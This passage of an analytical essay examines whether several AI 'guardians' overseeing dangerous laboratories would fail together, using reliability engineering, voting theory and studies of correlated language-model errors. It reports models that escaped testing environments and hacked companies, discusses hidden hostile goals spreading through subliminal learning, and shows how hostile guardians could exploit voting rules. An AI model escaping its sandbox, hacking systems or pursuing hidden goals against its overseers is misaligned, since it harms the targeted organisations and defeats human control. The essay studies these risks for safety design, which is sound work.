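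P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term on the right is the value expected if the programs failed independently. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. When one program fails, this suggests that the input was difficult, so the other is more likely to have failed too.

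If five guardians are each right nine times in ten and their errors are independent, a majority vote corrects nearly all their mistakes. But suppose 80 per cent of laboratories are easy and every guardian judges them correctly, while the rest are so ambiguous that each guardian is right only half the time. Each guardian is still right nine times in ten overall, but the majority will be wrong about half of the ambiguous laboratories, or 10 per cent of the total. The vote is then no more accurate than a single guardian, whether there are five guardians or fifty-one.

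Majority voting can even do harm. If a case misleads 60 per cent of possible guardians, one guardian has a 60 per cent chance of getting it wrong, a majority of three has a 65 per cent chance and a majority of five has a 68 per cent chance. Such cases may be rare in ordinary use, but someone who disguises a weapons project as vaccine research is trying to produce one. We therefore can't infer much about how hard the most important laboratories are to judge from the average across all laboratories.

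Redundancy still helps when hard inputs are only moderately hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of possible programs to fail. If failures were independent, five programs and a voter would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assume, it takes seventeen programs.

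Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that use deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. What is hard for a team using method A may then be easy for one using method B, and the chance that both fail becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if different inputs tend to be hard for each. Two programs built in suitably different ways can therefore fail together less often than if they failed independently. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that the same is theoretically possible for hardware.

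Suppose one guardian studies purchase records and another analyses air samples taken outside laboratories, and each has to guess, with even odds, about 20 per cent of the laboratories. If they guess about the same 20 per cent, both will be wrong about 5 per cent of all laboratories. If the two groups overlap only by chance, both will be wrong about 1 per cent, as independence would predict. If the groups do not overlap, the guardians will never be wrong together. Bishop describes something similar in real programs, where one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and another could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so they could never both cause a failure on the same input.

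So it matters whether the teams are merely separate or have to work differently. Five guardians from five laboratories that share their research, as in Bengio's network, might all find the same cases hard. Different methods won't help, though, when no useful evidence about a laboratory exists. And researchers can't use the theory to predict how reliable a particular set of guardians will be, because measuring θ for even one input would require many independently built guardians. They can more directly measure how far today's language models share their errors.

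### Shared causes and the fourth unit

Engineers often use a cruder model when they cannot measure difficulty case by case. It assumes that some fraction of each unit's failures, called the beta factor and written β, comes from causes that disable all the units together. The remaining failures are independent. If each unit fails with probability p, the chance that all n units fail is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

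If p is 0.01 and a tenth of failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), the first term is 0.001 however many units there are. The table shows the chance that every unit fails.

| Number of units | All failures independent | A tenth of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

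A second unit is worth adding because it cuts the risk to about a ninth. A fourth reduces the risk by less than a thousandth, whereas it would make the risk a hundred times smaller if the units failed independently. Halving β would help far more than adding a fourth unit, because it would halve the risk. The model's result for the fourth unit applies only if that unit is similar to the others, since one that worked differently might escape the shared cause.

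In software, the shared cause is often the specification. In a German experiment on reactor protection that Bishop reviews, three teams' programs had 104 faults at first, of which only 12 came from the specification. After testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification. Testing had removed most of the teams' own mistakes but few of those caused by the specification. Similarly, if five guardians worked from one rulebook and its definition of a dangerous experiment had a gap, all five could pass every test the rulebook's writers thought of and still overlook the same weapon.

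The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, after the same software error shut down both its main and backup navigation units. The two units were identical and measured the rocket's position and movement, and one was meant to take over if the other broke. Their software came from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds into the flight, a number representing its horizontal motion became too large for the 16 bits the software had set aside for it. The backup unit shut down, and the main one did the same a fraction of a second later. The flight computer then treated diagnostic data as real measurements and swung the engine nozzles so far that the rocket broke up.

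The calculation that failed served no purpose once Ariane 5 had left the ground. The official inquiry also criticised the decision to make a unit shut down whenever it detected an error of this kind. Shutting down made sense for a random hardware fault, since the other unit would probably still be working. But this error came from a mistake in software that both units ran, so the decision was disastrous, and a third or fourth identical unit would have shut down too.

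### How backups change behaviour

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra protection can make an organisation less safe. He examined the guarding of nuclear sites, where the obvious response to terrorism was to hire more guards, and identified three ways this could backfire.

Extra guards may introduce a new cause of failure. A thief might recruit one of them, and an insider with a gun and a pass can do far more damage than an outsider. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984. Adding guardian AIs may create the same risk if a single traitor could cause a catastrophe.

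People may also shirk when they know that someone else is on duty. Suppose an inspector working alone finds 95 per cent of dangerous shipments. If two inspectors each relax because of the other and find only 70 per cent, together they will find 91 per cent, even if their misses are independent. An AI may not relax in this way, but the laboratory that builds it can. If five laboratories each build a guardian, each may spend less on testing its own because it trusts the other four to catch any mistakes.

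Finally, a backup may encourage people to take greater risks. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA knew that hot gas was damaging the rubber rings that sealed the joints in its booster rockets. It tolerated the damage partly because each joint had a second ring behind the first, but cold weather could prevent both from sealing. Similarly, a government that trusted its guardians to stop any engineered pandemic might permit research it would otherwise have banned.

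In the early days of N-version programming, Avizienis suggested that combining versions that had not been through the usual testing might reduce costs while increasing reliability. According to Knight and Leveson, somebody even proposed buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists. Cutting costs this way would be reasonable only if the programs failed independently, and it would make several versions more likely to be faulty at once.

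Managers can reduce these failures by hiding from inspectors how many others are on duty and by adding fake dangerous shipments to see who notices. The same tests would work on careless guardians, though perhaps not on deceptive ones.

### Where diversity has helped

Programs that don't fail independently can still be safer together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that this was true even of Knight and Leveson's programs. The average single version failed on about 70 tests in 100,000, and the average group of three failed on about 4. If the versions had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about 0.1. In every controlled experiment Littlewood and his colleagues knew of, groups were on average more reliable than single programs.

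The improvement varied widely. *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues, 1991) studied 20 versions of an aerospace program written by 60 programmers from four universities. According to Bishop, the average group of three failed only four times less often than a single version, because many programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem. In a later experiment by the University of Iowa and the aerospace company Rockwell, with better-tested programs and closer control of changes to the specification, the improvement was about 13-fold, or about 58-fold when the researchers included the voting system's ability to correct errors.

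These are averages, and some groups of three in Knight and Leveson's experiment were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Someone who knew which program was best could have used it alone, but developers usually don't know. Littlewood and colleagues regard diversity as insurance against an unusually bad program. That argument applies well to guardians, since a guardian with a hidden flaw may look as good as any other.

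Engineers have also relied on diversity in practice. On the Airbus A310, two different programs running on different microprocessors control the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by too much for too long, the system disconnects and the crew uses backup procedures to land safely. Later Airbus aircraft use pairs of different computers in which one monitors the other, and if they disagree, another pair takes over. Canada's CANDU nuclear reactors have two different computer systems that operate separate shutdown mechanisms, so either can stop the reactor on its own.

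By 2001, according to Littlewood and colleagues, nobody had reported a catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in a system running several independently written programs. They regard this as only weak evidence that diversity helps, because the individual programs may have been good enough anyway. Boeing used different types of processor in its 777 but decided against diverse software, because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help to catch mistakes in the requirements.

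A test record with no joint failures is also poor evidence that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two of the programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but suppose the true rate is once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and anyone who then assumed independence would overestimate the pair's joint reliability a thousandfold. Tests can show that independence is false, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they cannot establish it for very rare failures. Guardians would have to prevent events that have never happened, so their failures would be even harder to study in advance.

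Most of the successful systems also have a safe response to disagreement, which guardians would lack. On the railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, two programs control the signals, and if their results differ, the signals turn red. The trains are late, but nobody is hurt. When guardians disagree about a laboratory, neither closing it nor leaving it open is sure to be safe. They could hold back a shipment of DNA for a day while they investigated, which would partly serve as a red light, but only if the danger were not immediate.

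Bishop suggests that diversity may be more useful at the level of the whole system. A nuclear reactor can have control rods that stop the reaction, boron in the cooling water that absorbs neutrons, and a concrete building that contains any radiation released. These work in such different ways that one misunderstanding is unlikely to defeat them all. Layered defences against pandemics, like those Buterin wants, have the same advantage. If a system that screened DNA orders had the wrong list of dangerous sequences, sewage monitoring could still reveal the outbreak, and air filters would slow it down. But the layers would not watch one another, and a screening system that had turned hostile could keep approving dangerous orders until people fell ill.

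## Whether today's AI systems share their failures

Nobody can test whether five guardians from separate laboratories would make the same mistakes, because no guardians exist. But researchers have tested hundreds of language models from competing companies, and if those models share mistakes, guardians built by separate teams might too.

### The same wrong answers

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so their overall agreement reveals little about shared faults. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On the Helm leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, the wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time, against a third for random guesses. On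 a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random guesses.

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. Shared origins also explain part of the agreement, since models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

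Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. It is called CAPA, and its formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models pick the same option. Chance agreement is the rate expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right 81 per cent of the time and pick the same wrong option 0.3 per cent of the time, so chance agreement is 81.3 per cent. If the models actually agree on 90 per cent of questions, κ is about 0.46. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

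AI models also grade similar models more leniently. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark the same answer as correct. A guardian auditing another's decision to leave a laboratory alone might approve it because both had misread the order forms in the same way.

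Models can give similar answers even when no answer is wrong. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 70 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, using software that scores how close two texts are in meaning. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71 to 82 per cent. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that two answers to the same request will score as similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs with different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 80 per cent similarity. Pairs from the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but nobody had collected human answers for comparison. Even if models do choose similar metaphors, that is weak evidence that they make the same errors of judgement.

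### Whether stronger models are more alike

Both 2025 studies of errors found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' data, pairs of more accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

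Newer models show the same pattern when they act as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three companies' models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. They made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of five much weaker models, which were right only 66 per cent of the time, had an average correlation of 0.20.

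Evidence from programming, by contrast, suggests that stronger models share fewer failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, apparently because they avoided simple mistakes that the weaker ones shared, but the study did not include the largest models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models on its 62 tasks, were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, while those of a weaker group had an average correlation of 0.90.

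So similarity often rises with capability, but not always. The exceptions are encouraging, but guardians would have to weigh evidence about a laboratory and reach a verdict, and the study of judges is closer to that task.

### How much a vote adds

Hossain and colleagues convert a correlation into an effective number of independent judges. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, it is

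n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three leading models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Five guardians with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.5, and adding more could never raise the figure above 1.8. These figures measure how much independent information the judges provide, but do not by themselves predict how often the majority will be right. On the 400 cases, the majority was right 93 per cent of the time, barely better than the average judge. On 300 cases from a dataset about the safety of AI responses, the majority was right 68 per cent of the time, while the judges averaged 71 per cent.

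Voting can also discard one member's correct answer. For 98.4 per cent of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. The majority was right on 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model based on how often each pair failed together predicted that all would fail on only 2.3 per cent. Seventeen problems are too few to estimate the gap precisely, but Chen also proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group will fail. If every guardian misjudges the same weapons laboratory, even a rule that lets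 any one of them act alone will not protect anyone.

### N-version programming with language models

AI has made Knight and Leveson's missile-defence experiment easy to repeat. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the original specification to five AI coding systems, which used 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. The study then ran each of these programs on a million more tests.

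The individual programs were very good, and 27 never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different coding systems did not reliably reduce shared failures. In 158 pairs from different systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same tests. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, and the most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

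Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. One program failed 10,469 times, which is more than half of all failures by individual programs, so much of the benefit came from outvoting it. This supports the argument for diversity as insurance against an unusually bad member, but it is weaker evidence that diversity protects against a mistake most members share.

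Nogueira and colleagues tested more varied tasks, using 12 models to write programs for 224 problems. A single program was fully correct 88 per cent of the time, and a vote among five raised this to 91 per cent. That gain was 44 per cent of what independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from one model, the share was only 24 per cent. Using different models therefore helped, but no pair of models did better than the best single model. The programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. A guardian's most important cases are likely to be unusual too.

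Programs that fail on different tests may still have the same underlying fault. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. A laboratory that tested two guardians on a limited set of cases could easily conclude that they fail independently when they share a fault.

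### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Guardians might also acquire faults from each other. Developers often train one model on another's output, and in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that this can pass on traits that the output doesn't appear to contain. They called this subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers, and the student sometimes developed the same obsession.

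Cloud and colleagues saw the trait pass between models that shared a base model (the general-purpose model from which developers make more specialised ones), but not between models with unrelated bases. The usual explanation is that training on the teacher's output pulls the student's internal numbers towards the teacher's, which reproduces the trait only if both models started with nearly the same numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that uses less computing power because it leaves most of a model unchanged and adjusts a small addition to it. If so, the danger depends partly on how developers train the student.

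Suppose five laboratories build their guardians on one base model to save money, and each trains its guardian on the others' past decisions. If one guardian has a hidden hostile goal, the others might pick it up from routine records of DNA orders, even though an inspector would see nothing wrong in those records. Using unrelated base models would probably prevent this, but a guardian trained on another's wrong verdicts would still tend to repeat them.

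### One testing firm and several break-ins

In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and hacked another organisation (Moon, 2026, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*). Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular, the firm that ran the test. Google made a similar disclosure in September (Moon, 2026, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*). According to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, a bug in the test environment let Gemini onto the internet, and it then guessed some passwords and found others in a public list.

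In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), Constantin reports that the firm Irregular traced breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to the same issue and told the companies in late July. The companies then informed the public separately, with Google last. TechRadar, however, links only Google, Meta and Anthropic to Irregular's tests.

This was a common-mode failure among fierce competitors, caused by a supplier they shared. It doesn't prove that their models would judge a situation alike, because the tests asked the models to hack, and Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases, unlike the models in some of the other incidents. A shared tester could do more harm to guardians if its tests couldn't detect a certain kind of deception. It might then approve five deceptive guardians, and the five certificates would look like strong evidence of safety.

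### What separation would cost

Guardians from separate laboratories would have much more in common than the firm that tests them. The table lists the main shared causes of failure and what it would take to remove each.

| Shared cause | How several guardians could fail together | Cost of separating it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | All learn the same falsehood, or text that an attacker planted | Each learns from less data, or its builders pay for new data |
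| Training methods | The same rewards teach all of them to hide mistakes | Some teams use less proven methods and may fall behind |
| Chips | One hidden flaw or interrupted supply affects all of them | New designs and factories take years and tens of billions of dollars |
| Cloud providers | One outage or break-in reaches several guardians | Each needs its own data centres, power and security staff |
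| Evaluators | One faulty test misses the same danger in all of them | Laboratories pay for repeated tests, and more outsiders handle dangerous systems |
| Staff | People who change jobs carry the same assumptions with them, or one spy gains access to several laboratories | Limits on changing jobs slow learning and leave each team short of specialists |

Running AI systems on separate chips and in separate data centres would protect mainly against breakdowns and sabotage. Errors of judgement depend more on training data and methods, which are hard to keep separate because every team has the same human record to learn from and wants to use the methods that work best.

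Simple changes do little to stop AI systems from failing together. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, varying the models' instructions hardly increased the benefit of voting, and varying the programming language increased it only slightly more. Hossain and colleagues trained a second copy of a judge from a different random starting point, which added only 0.11 to the effective number of judges.

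Adding a second evaluator is probably the best value, because it would cost far less than a second chip industry and could catch faults in every guardian. It should work alongside the first one. Irregular was able to trace several incidents to one fault because it worked for several companies. If each company had used a different tester, perhaps nobody would have made the connection.

### Whether guardians could differ more

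Today's models may be a poor guide to whether guardians would share their failures. Companies compete for the same customers and compare their models on the same tests, so they have little reason to build one that works differently. A government that wanted five independent guardians could pay for different designs. One might be a predictor without goals, while another worked mainly from air samples.

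Some measurements support the hope that governments could test many candidates and choose guardians that rarely fail together. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and weaker, openly available ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. Nogueira and colleagues found a pair of models whose programs, in groups of five, gave 69 per cent of the benefit that independent failures would have brought.

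But the weaker judges differed from the leading ones partly because they were wrong much more often. The group of eleven was right on 91.5 per cent of the 400 cases, slightly fewer than the three best models alone. Weak guardians would be a particular problem for Bengio's network, whose members must be able to stop one another. Nobody has yet shown that developers can make several leading models much more independent without making some of them worse.

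People may be less likely than AI systems to make the same errors as each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas correlations between human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3. A human panel might therefore add more independent information than a fourth AI, if its members had time to study the evidence and could understand it.

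Choosing guardians by their test results would also do little to prevent betrayal. These studies measure wrong answers and faulty programs, but they do not measure how often separately trained models would develop the same hostile goal. Two guardians could make quite different mistakes about laboratories and still share the goal of seizing power.

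## How many guardians must agree before acting

Guardians that share some of their faults may still do better together than alone, but they need a rule for combining their judgements into one decision. Under a k-of-n rule, an action goes ahead only if at least k of the n guardians approve it. If five guardians are deciding whether to close a laboratory, k = 1 lets any one of them close it, k = 3 requires a majority and k = 5 requires unanimity. A higher k means fewer wrongful closures but more missed threats.

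### Calculating both errors

Suppose each guardian approves an action with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that j particular guardians approve and the rest refuse is p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j). There are C(n, j) = n! / (j! × (n − j)!) ways to choose those j guardians. The action passes if j is at least k, so

P(action passes) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

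Both error rates come from this formula, with a different p for each. Suppose each guardian wrongly approves a harmful action with probability 0.05 and wrongly refuses a needed one with probability 0.10. For harmful actions p is 0.05, and with a majority rule the chance that one passes is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.0012

For needed actions p is 0.90, and the error rate is 1 minus the formula's result.

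| Approvals required (k) | Harmful action passes | Needed action fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

A guardian deciding alone would approve 5 per cent of harmful actions and block 10 per cent of needed ones. With five guardians, requiring two, three or four approvals lowers both error rates. Requiring only one approval lets more harmful actions through, and requiring all five blocks more needed ones. Moving from three approvals to four prevents about one more harmful action in 900 but blocks about one more needed action in 14.

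### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold depends on how common real threats are and how much worse one error is than the other. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the condition for a committee that accepts or rejects business projects. Applied to laboratories, it uses the ratio

R = (harmless cases / dangerous cases) × (cost of a wrongful closure / cost of a missed threat)

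In the example, a guardian is 18 times as likely to approve closing a dangerous laboratory as a harmless one (0.90 / 0.05), and 9.5 times as likely to refuse to close a harmless laboratory as a dangerous one (0.95 / 0.10). If the votes are independent, these factors multiply. A result of j approvals and 5 − j refusals is therefore 18^j / 9.5^(5 − j) times as likely for a dangerous laboratory as for a harmless one, and the guardians should close the laboratory if this ratio is greater than R. Two approvals give 0.38 and three give 65, so a majority rule is best when R lies between those values.

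| Best threshold | Range of R |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.000013 to 0.0022 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.0022 to 0.38 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.38 to 65 |
| 4 of 5 | 65 to 11,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 11,000 to 1.9 million |

Suppose one suspicious laboratory in 1,000 is making a weapon, and missing it would be 1,000 times as bad as closing a harmless laboratory. R is about 1, and three approvals are best. If missing a weapon were a million times as bad, R would be about 0.001 and one approval should be enough, even though the guardians would close more than a fifth of the harmless laboratories they examined.

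The majority rule is best over a wide range of R, so designers don't need a precise value. But for dangers that have never happened, they may not know R even roughly. If a missed threat is still 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is two guardians when one in 100 suspicious laboratories is dangerous, and four when one in 100,000 is. An attacker could also lower this base rate by sending the guardians many harmless but suspicious orders.

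Sah and Stiglitz assume that each member reduces its information to a yes or a no, because people cannot easily share everything they know. This discards details such as how strong each member's evidence is. One guardian might have photographs of the weapon while the other four have only mild doubts, and under majority rule the vote would be four to one against closure. AIs could share all their evidence much more easily than people can, but doing so would make their judgements less independent.

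### Condorcet's theorem and shared errors

The best-known argument for counting more votes comes from the French mathematician Condorcet. In 1785 he concluded that if voters are all equally likely to be right, are right more than half the time, and err independently, their majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

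Voters are no more likely than separately written programs to meet the independence condition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but one lying witness can still mislead them all. Under more realistic assumptions, the quality of the evidence limits how reliable even an enormous group can be. If the evidence points the right way in 90 per cent of cases, the wrong way in 4 per cent and neither way in the other 6 per cent, the majority's reliability approaches 93 per cent rather than 100 as more voters join.

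Shared errors weaken the case for high thresholds the most. If a tenth of each guardian's errors come from causes that mislead all five at once, a majority rule lets through 0.58 per cent of harmful actions instead of 0.12 per cent. Requiring unanimity reduces this only to 0.50 per cent, and still blocks 38 per cent of needed actions. The errors of today's leading models overlap much more than this example assumes.

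Discussion before a vote has mixed effects. According to the encyclopedia, people who share their sources each see a wider range of evidence, but their judgements also become more alike. As a compromise, the guardians could each record a verdict separately, then share their evidence and vote again. If all five changed their minds after reading the same document, the overseers would know which document to check.

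Condorcet's theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, as there is when guardians vote on whether a laboratory is making a weapon. But deciding whether closing it is worth a 1 per cent risk of war depends partly on values.

### A hostile member

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, all the members want the same thing and differ only in their judgement. A guardian with other aims may vote strategically. If an action needs the votes of k out of n guardians, t hostile guardians voting together can force it through on their own when t is at least k, and can block it when t is greater than n − k. Under unanimity, k equals n, so one hostile guardian can block any action.

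If three of five guardians must agree, two hostile guardians cannot decide anything alone, but even one can exploit the others' mistakes. It can get a harmful action approved if two of the four honest guardians approve it by mistake, and it can block a needed action if two of them wrongly refuse.

| Hostile guardians, with k = 3 | Harmful action passes | Needed action fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
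| 1 | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% |

With two hostile members, the group is worse than one honest guardian. These figures also depend on everyone receiving the same vote count, which may not happen if members lie to one another.

### How nuclear reactors vote

Reactor designers have to weigh similar errors. A protection system must shut the reactor down, or "trip" it, when a measurement such as pressure or power reaches a dangerous level, but one broken sensor should not cause a trip. *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual, explains how designers arrived at a two-of-four rule for one type of reactor.

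If a reactor has a single sensor, one fault could prevent a necessary shutdown. Adding a second sensor and letting either shut down the reactor fixes this, but then a fault in either can cause a false shutdown. With three sensors and a two-of-three rule, no single fault can cause or prevent a shutdown. But technicians testing one sensor's channel set it to signal a shutdown, so a false signal from either of the other two would shut down the reactor. With four channels, they can bypass the one they are testing, and the other three continue to work as a two-of-three system.

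Suppose each channel independently has a 1 per cent chance of giving a false alarm and a 1 per cent chance of missing a real danger.

| Rule | False trip | Missed trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.06% | 0.0004% |

Two of four is less than a majority, and it makes a false trip about 150 times as likely as a missed one. This fits Sah and Stiglitz's theory, because a missed trip can melt the reactor's core, while a false one usually means the utility loses some electricity. The protection system also trips the reactor if the system loses all its power. False trips still matter to operators. Idaho National Laboratory found that the protection system accounted for more reactor trips than anything except feedwater supply problems, and suggested ways to reduce the spurious ones.

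The two channels must also agree about the same measurement. The reactor will not trip if one channel detects low pressure and another detects high power. A similar rule for guardians would stop unrelated false alarms from jointly triggering action, but it might also prevent action against a laboratory that one guardian suspected because of its DNA orders and another because of its air samples.

Guardians that vote correctly still need a reliable way to carry out the decision. At the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, failures to shut down when needed accounted for 33 per cent of the estimated risk of a core melt, according to the NRC manual. In the main accident sequence, the protection system correctly signals a shutdown, but the circuit breakers that should cut power to the control rods fail to open. The plant has since added a second shutdown system, which has its own four pressure sensors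 and cuts the power at a different point. Guardians would have the same weakness if all five depended on one police force to close laboratories.

### Who can say no

Organisations face the same choice when they decide whose approval a project needs. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two structures. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if each level in turn approves it. In a polyarchy, a project that one unit rejects can go to another, and one approval is enough. These have the same error rates as unanimity and a one-vote rule, respectively, but they need fewer reviews because reviewing stops once the outcome is settled. A hierarchy of five guardians would give a harmful proposal only 1.05 reviews on average, since the first guardian would usually reject it.

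Martin Landau had argued that duplication could make public administration more reliable. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, the political scientist Heimann (1993) extended Landau's work to cover both wrongful action and wrongful inaction, and used the theory to study NASA before and after the disaster. NASA can launch when it is unsafe or delay a launch that would have been safe, and an extra approval that makes the first error rarer tends to make the second more common. Heimann's *Acceptable Risks* (1997) applies the theory to the US Food and Drug Administration as well. During the AIDS epidemic, the agency had to avoid approving dangerous drugs without keeping useful ones from dying patients.

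The Challenger launch also shows how a veto can fail. Allan McDonald, who ran the booster rocket programme at the manufacturer, Thiokol, thought the launch too risky and refused to sign the approval. Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made* recounts that his boss, Joe Kilminster, signed it instead. If someone else can sign when a person refuses, a rule that appears to require that person's consent requires only that somebody consents.

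The same thing could happen to guardians. Suppose one designated guardian must review each closure, but a government that wants a rival's laboratory closed can take a rejected proposal to another guardian. If it can try all five, its chance of getting a harmful closure approved rises from 5 per cent to 22.6 per cent. To prevent this, a refusal would have to stay attached to the proposal, and anyone who resubmitted it would have to provide new evidence. The rule would also need enforcement, perhaps through physical locks that open only with enough approvals.

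### Different thresholds for different actions

Guardians can use different thresholds for different actions. One vote out of five might be enough to hold a shipment for a day, while closing a laboratory might require a majority and an irreversible action, such as destroying the laboratory, might require four votes.

Sah and Stiglitz's condition supports this arrangement if the harms from acting wrongly differ enough. In the earlier case, one suspicious laboratory in 1,000 is dangerous. If wrongly holding a shipment does a millionth as much harm as missing a weapon, R is about 0.001 and the best threshold is one guardian. If wrongly closing a laboratory does a thousandth as much harm as missing a weapon, R is about 1 and the best threshold is three. If destroying a laboratory by mistake could start a war as bad as the pandemic, R is about 1,000 and the best threshold is four. This calculation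 treats the three actions as equally good at stopping the weapon. In practice, a pause only delays the weapon, so it is useful only if the guardians can learn something new before it ends.

A one-vote pause would also be easy to abuse. Even honest guardians would hold up 22.6 per cent of harmless shipments, and a hostile one could hold up all of them. Pauses should therefore expire, perhaps after a day, unless two guardians vote to extend them. A second extension should require three votes. Limiting how many pauses each guardian may order would restrain a hostile member, but an attacker could send decoys until the honest guardians had used up their pauses.

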